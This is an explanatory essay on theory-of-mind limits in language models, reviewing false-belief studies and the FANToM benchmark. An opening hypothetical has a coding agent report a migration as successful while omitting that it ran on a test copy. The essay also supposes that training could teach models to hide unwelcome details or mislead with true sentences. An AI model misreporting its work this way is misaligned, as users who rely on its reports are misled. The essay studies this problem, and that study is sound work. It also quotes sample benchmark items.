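# Limits of Theory of Mind in Language Models as a Cause of Listeners' False Beliefs

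## How an accurate and sincere answer can leave a false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. People rely on it when deciding how much to say. A radiologist, for example, describes a scan differently to a surgeon than to the patient. Language models must also decide how much to say in every answer. If a model misjudges what the reader already knows, even an entirely true answer can leave the reader with a false belief.

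An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a file editor or a terminal. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to migrate a company's customer database, which means changing its structure. The agent writes a script and runs it on a database whose address it finds in the project's settings. That database is a test copy, as its name shows. The script completes, and the agent reports that "the migration finished without errors". The address is in the log of the agent's tool calls, but a few hundred lines up, where the user has no reason to look. The user concludes that the live database has changed and releases software that depends on the new structure.

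The failure has four conditions, and the story meets all of them. First, the statement is true. Second, the agent does not aim to mislead. Third, the user forms a false belief rather than just failing to learn something, and is now confident that the live database has changed. Fourth, neither side notices the mistake, though the user could have quickly corrected it by asking whether the agent meant the live database.

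### Lies, errors and deliberate misleading

Small changes to the story would make it a different kind of case. If the agent had written that the live database now had the new structure, while its own log showed the test copy's address, it would have lied, or at least contradicted its own information. If the script had thrown an error and the agent had overlooked it, the report would have been factually wrong, and anyone could have found the error by reading the log. If the agent had chosen the words "finished without errors" to keep the user from asking which database it had used, it would have deliberately misled the user with a true sentence. And a user who read the report and wondered which database the agent had used would not have a false belief, but would only be missing a fact they could get by asking one question.

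The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A fact-checker would find no errors in the migration report, and someone looking for deceptive intent would find none. Making the agent more truthful, or more careful to check that its script worked, would not change the sentence.

Nobody can yet read a model's beliefs or intentions from its internal workings with confidence, so this section uses "sincere" in a narrow sense. A model's statement is sincere if it agrees with the information in the model's context (all the text available when it answers, including instructions, tool results and its own reasoning), if nothing there points to a goal that the user's false belief would serve, and if the model gives the missing fact as soon as someone asks for it. This definition does not require the model to believe anything in the way a person does. It leaves some cases unclear, because training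 that rewards the answers people like could teach a model to omit unwelcome details without any trace of a motive in its written reasoning. From outside, such an omission would look just like an innocent one.

### From silence to a false belief

The agent's report does not mention the live database. The user inferred that part, and *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, explains how listeners make such inferences. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative, and he described what cooperation involves in a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Keysar (2008) gives an everyday example in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, a review of experiments on how speakers and listeners misjudge each other. When a colleague asks where he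 lives, he does not answer "in Chicago", because the colleague already knows that.

Listeners also use the maxim to draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The user in the story wanted the live database changed, and a cooperative agent would mention anything that defeated this purpose, such as running the script on a copy. The agent mentioned no such thing, so the user concluded that the script had run on the live database. Each step is reasonable, but the reasoning relies on an unstated and false premise, that the agent realised the user did not know about the copy. A speaker who thinks the listener already knows a fact leaves it out in good faith, and a listener who has never heard of it takes the omission as a sign that there is no such fact.

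The same report would not mislead an engineer who had set up the test copy that morning. Whether the sentence misleads depends on who reads it, so the speaker needs to represent what the listener knows, believes and can see, and use this to decide what to say. The following sections call this listener modelling. Saying everything doesn't solve the problem, because the maxim also limits how much the speaker should say, and a user who receives all four hundred lines of the log is hardly better off than one who receives a single sentence.

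People can also leave each other with false beliefs by answering accurately and sincerely. Keysar recalls a trip to a Jerusalem bookshop before Passover, when his wife pointed to a table of Haggadahs, the text for the ritual meal, and asked whether the Seder was going to be all in Hebrew. "Of course," he replied, truthfully, and went on browsing. She had meant that they should buy a copy in English and thought this too obvious to miss, so she wrongly concluded that he had understood her and was being rude. He had meant no slight, and he needed two days to work out why she was not speaking to him.

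### False beliefs and common ground

The false-belief task is a standard psychological test of whether someone can keep another person's belief apart from the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). Children followed a story in which a boy puts some chocolate in one place and leaves, and his mother moves it to another while he is away. They then had to say where the boy would look for it when he came back. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where the boy thinks it is. Researchers have since given many versions of this task to language models.

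Children younger than about four tend to name the object's real location. Between four and five they begin to answer from the absent person's point of view, and Keysar cites studies that found the same progression in China and in isolated communities without writing. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, younger children passed as often as older ones once the task no longer required them to set aside what they knew. This suggests that younger children fail at least partly because their own knowledge gets in the way, and their errors need not mean that they lack the idea of a belief.

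The migration story resembles the one about the chocolate. The user, like the boy, has not seen what happened, and the agent, like the child, has watched all of it. But the agent's job is harder because nobody prompts it to think about what the user knows, as the child is prompted when asked where the boy will look. The agent has to consider this on its own, in the middle of other work, and then write with the user's knowledge in mind.

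Speakers can safely leave out whatever is already in the common ground, meaning the things that speaker and listener both know and know that they share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker spelled out the second condition in *Common Ground* (2002): everyone in the conversation must accept the point, believe that the others accept it, believe that the others believe this, and so on. The test copy's address doesn't meet this condition just by being in a log the user could open. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), described how people build common ground as they talk. A speaker puts something forward, the listener gives some sign of having understood, and they continue until both have enough evidence for their purpose. That evidence can be as slight as a nod during gossip or as explicit as a pilot repeating an air traffic controller's instruction.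 An agent usually gets no such sign from the user after its closing report.

### The curse of knowledge

A speaker who knows more than the listener has a particular handicap here. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave this handicap its usual name, which they credit to Robin Hogarth, and measured it with money at stake. They gave 51 business students a report on each of eight real companies and asked them to predict the company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later received the same reports with the actual 1980 figure included and had to guess the first group's average prediction.

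The best guess ignores the actual figure, since the earlier students did not have it. Camerer and his co-authors wrote the departure from this ideal as

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

Here X is the company's earnings, and I₀ is what the uninformed students knew. I₁ is what the informed students knew, which includes I₀ and the answer. The left-hand side is the informed student's estimate of the uninformed forecast. The informed student sets the extra knowledge aside completely if w is 0, and behaves as though everyone else had it if w is 1.

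The informed students' guesses leaned towards the figure they should have ignored, even though they earned a dollar for every guess within 10% of the right answer. The 13 students who learned the correct average after each guess were no less biased than the 19 who did not, though a modest improvement would not show up in groups that small. The bias in students' judgments was about half as large when they traded, in groups of nine, assets that paid out the uninformed students' average prediction.

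The example of one company, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how the bias may arise. The chemicals firm had earned $3.37 a share in 1979. According to the report, an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and would reduce earnings less in 1980. The firm actually earned $3.66 a share in 1980. To somebody who knows this, the remark about 30 cents stands out, and it is easy to assume that any reader would have noticed it. An agent with the word "test" in its context can make much the same mistake, by treating the word as something everyone can see.

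In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007), adults' knowledge of where an object was affected their predictions of where someone without that knowledge would look. In the story they were given, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin was in "another container" gave the red one 23% and the blue one 71%. Those who knew that it was in the red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, gave red 34% and blue 59%.

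That experiment had about 50 people in each group, and the effect shrank when others repeated it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran it seven times with larger samples and found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original data. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, tested 225 people online and did not find the main effect. A later set of three experiments, *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the effect again, at 0.31 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but small. Adults asked directly what an absent person believes mostly answer well.

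Speakers can be poor judges of whether they have been understood. In her Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) had people tap out the rhythms of familiar songs from a list of 25 and estimate whether a listener would recognise them. Listeners heard only the taps and rarely recognised the song, but the tappers, who also heard the tune in their heads, greatly overestimated their success.

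Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, found the same with ordinary sentences. In 40 pairs, one person read out lines such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", trying to convey one of two meanings, and then judged whether the partner had understood it. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but the true rate was 61%. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, when listeners picked the wrong meaning, speakers still believed they had been understood 46% of the time. The speakers knew that every sentence was ambiguous, which people seldom know in normal conversation.

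The curse of knowledge does not explain all of this. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that Keysar and Henly also played the recordings to 37 people who knew the intended meaning but had not spoken the lines. These overhearers estimated the success rate at 56%, slightly below the actual rate. Knowing the intended meaning was not enough to produce the overconfidence, so something about the effort of speaking must have added to it.

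Listeners are no better than speakers at noticing a misunderstanding. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers on phrases with four possible meanings each. Listeners chose the intended meaning 44% of the time, but speakers thought the figure was 70% and listeners thought it was 85%. In 61% of rounds, both believed the listener had understood, and in 48% of those rounds they were wrong. Listeners could not ask follow-up questions, so the figures apply more directly to notes and emails, which an agent's report resembles, than to conversation. Misunderstandings can also go unnoticed when the stakes are high. The same paper cites a study of hospital doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify as most important what the outgoing doctor considered most important, yet both rated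 the handover highly.

### Three places where listener modelling can fail

A speaker may have no evidence of what the listener knows. The migration request could have been a single line, with nothing in the agent's context to show whether the user had heard of a test copy. A careful speaker would then ask, or state the fact in case the listener doesn't know it. Human speakers often fail to allow for what a listener may not know. In an experiment that Keysar reviews, people sent sarcastic and serious messages by voice and by email. Recipients understood the voice messages much better, but the senders expected them to understand both equally well.

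A speaker may also have evidence about what the listener has in mind and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The user might have written that customers were waiting for the new feature, which suggests the live database, and the agent might still have assumed that the user meant a rehearsal. Camerer's students made this kind of mistake when they credited others with knowledge those people lacked. Familiarity can make the problem worse. Keysar and a colleague found that the more information two people shared, the more they confused each other when they talked about something new. Keysar attributes this to speakers relying on a rough estimate of how much they have in common instead of checking each fact.

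The third possibility is that the speaker has an accurate picture of the listener but does not use it. The clearest human evidence comes from listeners. In a game that Keysar's laboratory has run many times, a "director" asks the participant to move objects, such as "the small truck". The participant can see an even smaller truck and knows that the director cannot see it. Adults still looked at the hidden truck first, as quickly as children did. After looking at it, 21% of adults reached for it, compared with 51% of children. Across these experiments, about 80% of adults made such a mistake at least once. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) had already reported the same pattern in eye movements, with people not limiting their search to the objects both sides knew about.

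All of these adults could have correctly answered a question about what the director could see, but applying that knowledge took effort. They did worse when the experimenters also gave them strings of numbers to remember. This failure to apply what they knew is not inevitable. Native Mandarin speakers at the University of Chicago, playing in Mandarin, were almost never misled by the hidden object, while most native English speakers were misled at least once. Keysar attributes this difference to a cultural habit of attending to the other person.

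Speakers also fail to use this kind of knowledge. In one study that Keysar describes, medical experts answered patients' written questions. A patient's plain wording was good evidence of what that patient would understand. Yet experts who had just consulted a technical source used as much jargon with these patients, who had never seen the source, as with patients who wrote technically.

Researchers who study language models make the same distinction between explicit theory of mind, which is stating correctly what someone believes, and applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict, judge or act. Asking the migration agent whether the user knows that the script ran on a test copy, and then what the report to the user should contain, would show whether the agent misjudges what the user knows or judges it correctly but doesn't use it. If the agent answers "no" to the first question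 and then leaves the test copy out of the report, it has recognized what the user doesn't know but hasn't applied that in writing the report.

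## False-belief stories and what happens when they are altered

Asking a model what someone believes is the most direct way to test its theory of mind, and psychologists had been writing suitable questions for decades. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on many false-belief stories. The models often answer correctly, but researchers disagree about why. Much of the evidence comes from altering a story slightly so that the correct answer changes.

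### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In the unexpected-contents task, which is related to the story about the moved chocolate, a container has the wrong label. In one version, a woman called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. The model then completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

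The correct word is "chocolate" because Sam can rely only on the label, so the model must answer without using the information that the bag contains popcorn. A further prompt, in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, checks that the model can still identify the contents as popcorn.

If the bag is transparent and everything else stays the same, including the wrong label, Sam can see the popcorn, so the correct word is "popcorn". To get this right, the reader has to infer that Sam looks at the bag when she reads its label, can see through the plastic, recognises popcorn, and trusts her eyes over a label. A model that always answers with the label therefore passes with the opaque bag and fails with the transparent one.

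In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave the transparent version to GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's best models. The model put 99% of its probability on "chocolate" as the next word when the bag was opaque, and still put 95% on "chocolate" and none on "popcorn" when it was transparent. It did better on a less direct prompt, which described Sam as delighted with her find and ended "She loves eating". For that prompt, it put 58% on "popcorn" and 36% on "chocolate". An earlier version of the paper reported a failure on this prompt too, but Ullman found that an accidental double space had put "chocolate" ahead.

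### The dispute from 2023 to 2024

The models in this early dispute are long out of date, and their scores matter now mainly because people still argue about them. Michal Kosinski started the dispute in February 2023 with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. By Ullman's account, that paper found that the best models performed as well as nine-year-old children. For the 2024 journal version, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Keller and Eisenmann's (2026) review of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*.

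Kosinski argued that either the models that pass these tasks have theory of mind, or the tasks are not a valid measure of it and psychologists need to re-examine what they have been measuring in children. Kosinski accepted that the tasks were valid and that the models had passed.

Ullman denied that they had. Besides the transparent bag, he tried versions in which Sam cannot read, in which a friend she believes has told her about the popcorn, and in which she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of at least 87% each time. He also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. It gave the same answer when Mark had phoned John to tell him about the move and John had believed him. When the question was where Mark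 thinks the cat is, it gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small problems rather than learned 99% of multiplication. He also rejected the dilemma, because a task can be a good measure for children, who have had far less language to learn from than a model, and still be a poor one for a machine that may reach the answer in a different way.

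Ullman's evidence was a set of examples from one model, and he did not list every case he had tried. Such examples can show that an ability is not general, but not how often it fails. To measure that, Natalie Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations systematically to Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories correctly, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024).

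Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people, testing each model in 15 separate chats. On ordinary false-belief stories, the models and the human participants all scored at or near the maximum. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models again did badly, but 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had considered these changes trivial for anyone with a theory of mind, but they evidently are not. A model's error on an altered story therefore can't show that the model lacks something people have unless people are tested on the same story.

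Some critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included the published tasks, a problem known as contamination. Strachan's team had written new stories with the same logic and different content, and the models did almost as well on these. It is therefore unlikely that they were repeating memorized answers, but they could still have learned a template in which one person leaves, another moves an object, and the answer is the object's original location. The template still gives the right answer when only the names and objects change, so to detect it, an experimenter has to change the story in a way that changes the answer.

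### Whether the models misread the scene

A model might also fail the transparent-bag story because it misunderstands the bag rather than Sam. Pi and colleagues tested this by adding the missing inferences to the story one at a time. They used 14 stories about mislabelled containers and gave the models each version 20 times. Each time, the model had to complete a sentence such as "She loves eating" with either the contents or the label.

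GPT-4 chose correctly 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. Adding that the character looks at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and also adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%.

Pi and colleagues tested whether the longer story helped merely by putting more words between the label and the question, or by mentioning the character's mind at all. GPT-4 scored 27% when the character recognised what the label said, and 56% when the story said she "visualizes" what was inside. Neither change helped as much as having her recognise the contents. The older GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching only 54%.

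These results count against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching surface patterns, since the repaired stories were no closer to the familiar ones than the stories it had failed. They also explain part of Ullman's result. They do not rule out a weakness in the model's theory of mind, though, because a story that says the character recognises the popcorn nearly states what she believes. The model then only has to connect that belief with her delight. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that inferring what people recognise from what they look at is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Speakers need to make that inference constantly, because listeners rarely say what they have noticed.

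### Stories in which the character is right

If a test consists entirely of false-belief stories, a model can answer every question correctly by always attributing the outdated belief to the character. Strachan and colleagues found a similar problem in another task. In one of its stories, Lisa insults a friend's new curtains, and the model must answer whether she knew they were new. The correct answer to these questions was always no. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than the human participants on this one. Follow-up tests suggested that it may simply have been inclined to answer that characters didn't know.

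True-belief controls expose a bias toward naming the old location. In these stories, the character stays and watches the object move, so the correct answer is the new location. A model that always names the old location scores 100% on false-belief stories, 0% on true-belief stories and 50% overall.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 passages with this control built in. The passages are variants of 12 scenarios. In one of them, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either watches her do it or does not see it. The passage ends either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". Trott's team also varied which room the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the latest one. They then computed the log odds of the two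 possible next words:

log odds = log P(hall) − log P(study)

A positive value means the model favours the hall, where Ed left the keys. The value should be positive if Ed didn't see the keys being moved and negative if he did.

Of 41 open-weight models, 14 reliably shifted their log odds in the right direction. The best, versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, answered 74.5% of the passages correctly. The average model scored 56.4%, little better than guessing, while 613 people who each read one passage scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The sample excluded the leading commercial models, so these scores describe smaller open models and don't set an upper limit for language models in general.

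Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models and looked at true and false beliefs separately. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The wording of the last sentence mattered too. "Thinks" helped the models when Ed was wrong and hurt them when he was right. The pattern is plain in OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

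| OLMo 2 size | Ed missed the move: "goes to get" | Ed missed the move: "thinks" | Ed watched the move: "goes to get" | Ed watched the move: "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter version scores 94% on false-belief stories when the question uses the word "thinks", but only 19% when Ed watches the keys move. Someone who ran only the first test might conclude that the model understands beliefs well.

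Kouwenhoven and colleagues point to how people use the verb "thinks" to explain why it matters so much. A speaker who knows that Ed is right will normally say that Ed "knows" where the keys are, so "Ed thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. A model trained on billions of such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with error. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" shifted human readers towards the outdated location about as strongly as it shifted the average model. But what Ed had seen influenced people far more than it influenced any of the 41 models.

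OLMo 2's developers released its training text and saved copies of the model from throughout training, so researchers can also see when the ability appears. The 7-billion-parameter version passed 80% on a grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. It needed at least 300 billion before its false-belief score stayed above chance, and even then the score fluctuated. The opposite trends for true and false beliefs emerged during pre-training, so later training in following instructions did not create them. Kouwenhoven's team searched the training text for the 192 passages and found no copies. The training data did include archived web pages that link to the test, but those pages did not contain the stories.

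### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them to do this on problems with checkable solutions. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several reasoning models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan's team wrote new ones on the same principles. In one version, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that is labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys. In another, he puts the toys in an ordinary box and writes the label himself.

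The experimenters could switch Claude's reasoning on and off, which gave the cleanest comparison. Excluding two stories that almost every model failed, Claude earned full marks on all ten questions with reasoning and the equivalent of seven out of ten without it. In one case, Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe his own false label because it would "override his memory" of filling the box. When the experimenters asked why, Claude changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there.

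de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers that were already within their reach, and does not give them a new ability. Claude's correction fits that view. But the experiment is small, with few answers per question, and the rules gave a partial mark to a model that corrected itself after the follow-up question. GPT-5, the newest commercial model in any of these experiments, has since had successors.

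The two stories that the models failed are weaker evidence against them than they seem. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The experimenters counted "suitcase" as the correct answer to where Adu will look, since the flower is in plain view. Every model answered "chest", and de Haan and colleagues suggest that the models could not picture the scene. However, Ullman's original included the sentence "John looks around the room". The new version has no equivalent, and it states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could reasonably answer "chest" for the moment when Adu walks in.

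More reasoning can also make a model less accurate about true beliefs, which false-belief scores alone don't measure. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of reworded stories about moved objects. With little reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. With a lot of reasoning, it answered 99.5% and 28.5% correctly. Its average was 64% both times, so the extra reasoning made it far more likely to attribute false beliefs but no better at telling when someone holds one. The larger o1's true-belief score instead rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%.

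Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise found that open models with reasoning training did worse on true beliefs. But they recorded the probability of the very next word, so these models had no chance to reason first. Kim's figures better reflect how such models behave in use, and they show the same bias towards false beliefs.

### The same problem in another setting

A model with a general grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should apply that understanding equally well to stories about different things. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this with two settings that share the same logic. In the first, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and the character likes or dislikes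 each fruit. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

The second setting is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the nearby box and the late film to the distant basket, so every combination in one setting has a counterpart in the other.

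In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a simple model of human reasoning that combines beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, which would have been close to 1 if it had applied the same principles to both. A researcher who tested only the fruit setting might have missed this inconsistency.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's explanations of actions matched its predictions. The two are connected by Bayes' rule:

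P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

Here m is the mental state to be inferred, such as a belief about the box, a is the action, and n is the character's other mental states. A belief explains an action well to the extent that it would have made the action likely. If GPT-4o predicts that someone who believes the box holds only a disliked fruit will walk to the basket, then it should rate that belief as likely when it sees someone walk to the basket. Its inferences did not closely match its own predictions in either setting. GPT-4o also fell short on a more lenient test, which required only that the mental states it inferred would lead it to predict the observed action.

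The evidence comes from one model, GPT-4o, tested in November 2024. The two settings are logically equivalent, but a sensible person might treat them differently, because waiting an hour and a half for a film is a different kind of sacrifice from walking 50 steps. GPT-4o was also much more consistent about the character's beliefs than about the character's desires, and beliefs matter more for the question of what a listener knows. Its answers in the two settings correlated at 0.78 for what the character believed and 0.18 for what the character liked.

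### Four explanations of a correct answer

The simplest explanation for a correct answer is that the model memorized the story. Researchers can test for this directly by using new stories and searching the training text, and OLMo 2's results show that a model can succeed on passages that were not in its training text. It is harder to establish whether the model has learned the general template. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training a model on text without any stories of this type. If that model still passed, it could not be relying on the template.

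The model may instead rely on word statistics, such as the association between "thinks" and being wrong. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar suggestion in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, and recommend adding tests for associative learning to his controls, as researchers do with animals. The 192 passages can test for this because the verb and the order of the rooms vary independently of what Ed saw. A model that relies only on the verb will give the same answer whether or not Ed watched the keys move. The verb strongly influences the models' answers, but the best models also respond to what Ed saw, so the verb cannot fully explain the results.

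Another possibility is a general skill at noticing that a record no longer matches the world. Suppose someone photographs a cat in a basket, and the cat then moves to a box. To say where the cat is in the photograph, a model has to separate the old location from the new one, but it doesn't have to track anyone's beliefs. If a model uses the same machinery for photographs as for people, it may not be reasoning specifically about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, report such an overlap inside the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, though they do not rule out additional processes specific to beliefs.

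The remaining explanation is that the model attributes beliefs, in the sense that it works out what a character has seen or heard and answers accordingly. If so, it should succeed with true beliefs as well as false ones, whatever the verb, and in new settings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it is equally accurate whether the character is right or wrong. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude people, since the adults who read these passages also found true beliefs somewhat harder. The size of the gap is a more reasonable measure, and it was much larger in OLMo 2 than in people.

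These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. It could follow Ed's beliefs mostly through a general skill at tracking outdated records, while the word "thinks" makes one answer or the other more likely.

### From characters to listeners

A model that answers correctly about Sam or Ed has inferred a belief it was asked about, from a story that spelled out who saw what. The coding agent in the migration example is neither asked what the user believes nor told what the user has seen. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the classic tasks as "spectatorial" because those taking them predict events in which they have no part. The agent does have a part, since what the user believes depends on what it writes. Passing the classic tasks therefore shows that a model can infer a belief when asked, but not whether it will do so unprompted and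 write accordingly.

The effect of a failure depends on which kind of belief the model misses. A model that misses false beliefs treats people as though they had the same information it has, so it would leave the test copy out of the migration report. A model that misses true beliefs makes the opposite mistake and tells people what they have just seen for themselves, which wastes their time but is much less likely to mislead them.

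The results for OLMo 2 suggest that wording can determine which mistake a model makes. When the sentence contained "thinks", the larger versions attributed false beliefs too readily. Without that word, they more often had Ed go to where the keys really were, although he had no way of knowing. Writing a report resembles the version without "thinks", because nothing in the task draws attention to the reader's beliefs. If the pattern carries over, tests of what a character thinks will overestimate how well a model allows for an uninformed reader. This is a conjecture, because the passages describe characters and the models in the table had not yet been trained for conversation.

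False-belief stories also don't test whether a model can predict what a listener will infer from an omission. Sam forms her belief from a label, and Ed forms his from where he last put his keys. The user in the migration example formed a false belief from what the agent's report left out. To prevent this, the agent would have had to predict the user's inference.

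## FANToM: tracking who heard what in a conversation

In a false-belief story, the narrator usually tells the reader who saw what. A conversation has no narrator, so anyone following it must keep track of who was present to know what each person has heard. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests this ability with 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions.

OpenAI's language model InstructGPT wrote the conversations, in which people who have just met make small talk about topics such as pets or retirement. People leave for one of 64 preset reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, and the others carry on talking. Whenever someone joined or came back, GPT-4 identified the information that person had missed and nobody had since repeated, and wrote questions about it. Paid checkers read all the conversations and verified the answers to the multiple-choice belief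 questions. Kim and colleagues then removed the question sets that the checkers had marked as wrong, roughly 8.6% of the total.

### One missed remark and six kinds of question

In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey returns, and nobody mentions the breed again. The model receives the transcript and answers six kinds of question about the dog's breed.

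| Kind of question | What the model is asked | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know |
| Belief, two options | The same, with "golden retriever" as the wrong option | Kailey does not know |
| Answerability, list | Who can correctly answer the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Can David answer it? (and so on for each person) | No for Kailey, yes for the rest |
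| Information access, list | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (and so on for each person) | No for Kailey, yes for the rest |

The information-access questions state the dog's breed, but the answerability questions don't, so the model has to find it in the transcript before working out who heard it. In the belief questions, the wrong answer was designed to share more words with the transcript than the right one, so a model that finds the passage about the dog and repeats it will fail. One version of InstructGPT chose the right option 17.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It mostly answered as if the absent person knew what was in the transcript.

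Kailey is only missing a fact, but other characters in the benchmark form false beliefs. Anna tells Sabrina that she got through her hardest workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina comes back after this and hears Anna say that upbeat songs motivate her. According to the answer key, Gina now believes that Anna got through those workouts with music. Gina has filled the gap in what she knows with the most closely related thing she heard, much as the user in the migration example filled a gap in the agent's report.

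### The "All" score and illusory theory of mind

Kim and colleagues report a strict score called "All". A model gets credit for a fact only if it correctly answers every kind of question about it except the free-answer one. A list counts as wrong if it leaves out even one name or includes an extra one. A still stricter score, "All*", includes the free answer. For the fact about Linda's dog, the model must get at least eleven answers right: one choice between two options, two lists, and eight yes-or-no answers, with one on answerability and one on information access for each of four people.

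The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time. It gave a correct list for only 37.8% of the answerability questions and 36.4% of the information-access questions, and its "All" score was 12.3%. Human participants scored 93.8%, 90.6% and 90.6% on these three question types, and their "All" score was 87.5%.

Kim and colleagues base their description of "illusory" theory of mind on these uneven answers. All six kinds of question depend on who is aware of the fact. Working out that Kailey doesn't know the breed requires working out that she missed the remark, which should also be enough to leave her off the list. A model that gets the belief right but the list wrong has probably reached the right answer in some other way. People's answers fit this reasoning, since their overall score was only about three points below their scores on the lists. Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4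 have theory of mind capabilities?*, concluded that the ability had "not yet emerged in any manner".

That conclusion was too strong. A model could register that Kailey missed the remark and still be marked wrong for leaving Sally off the list. The strict score also magnifies small errors. A model that got each of the eleven answers right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 57%. Uneven answers are good evidence that an ability is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it is absent. GPT-4 was severely unreliable, getting nearly two-thirds of the lists wrong.

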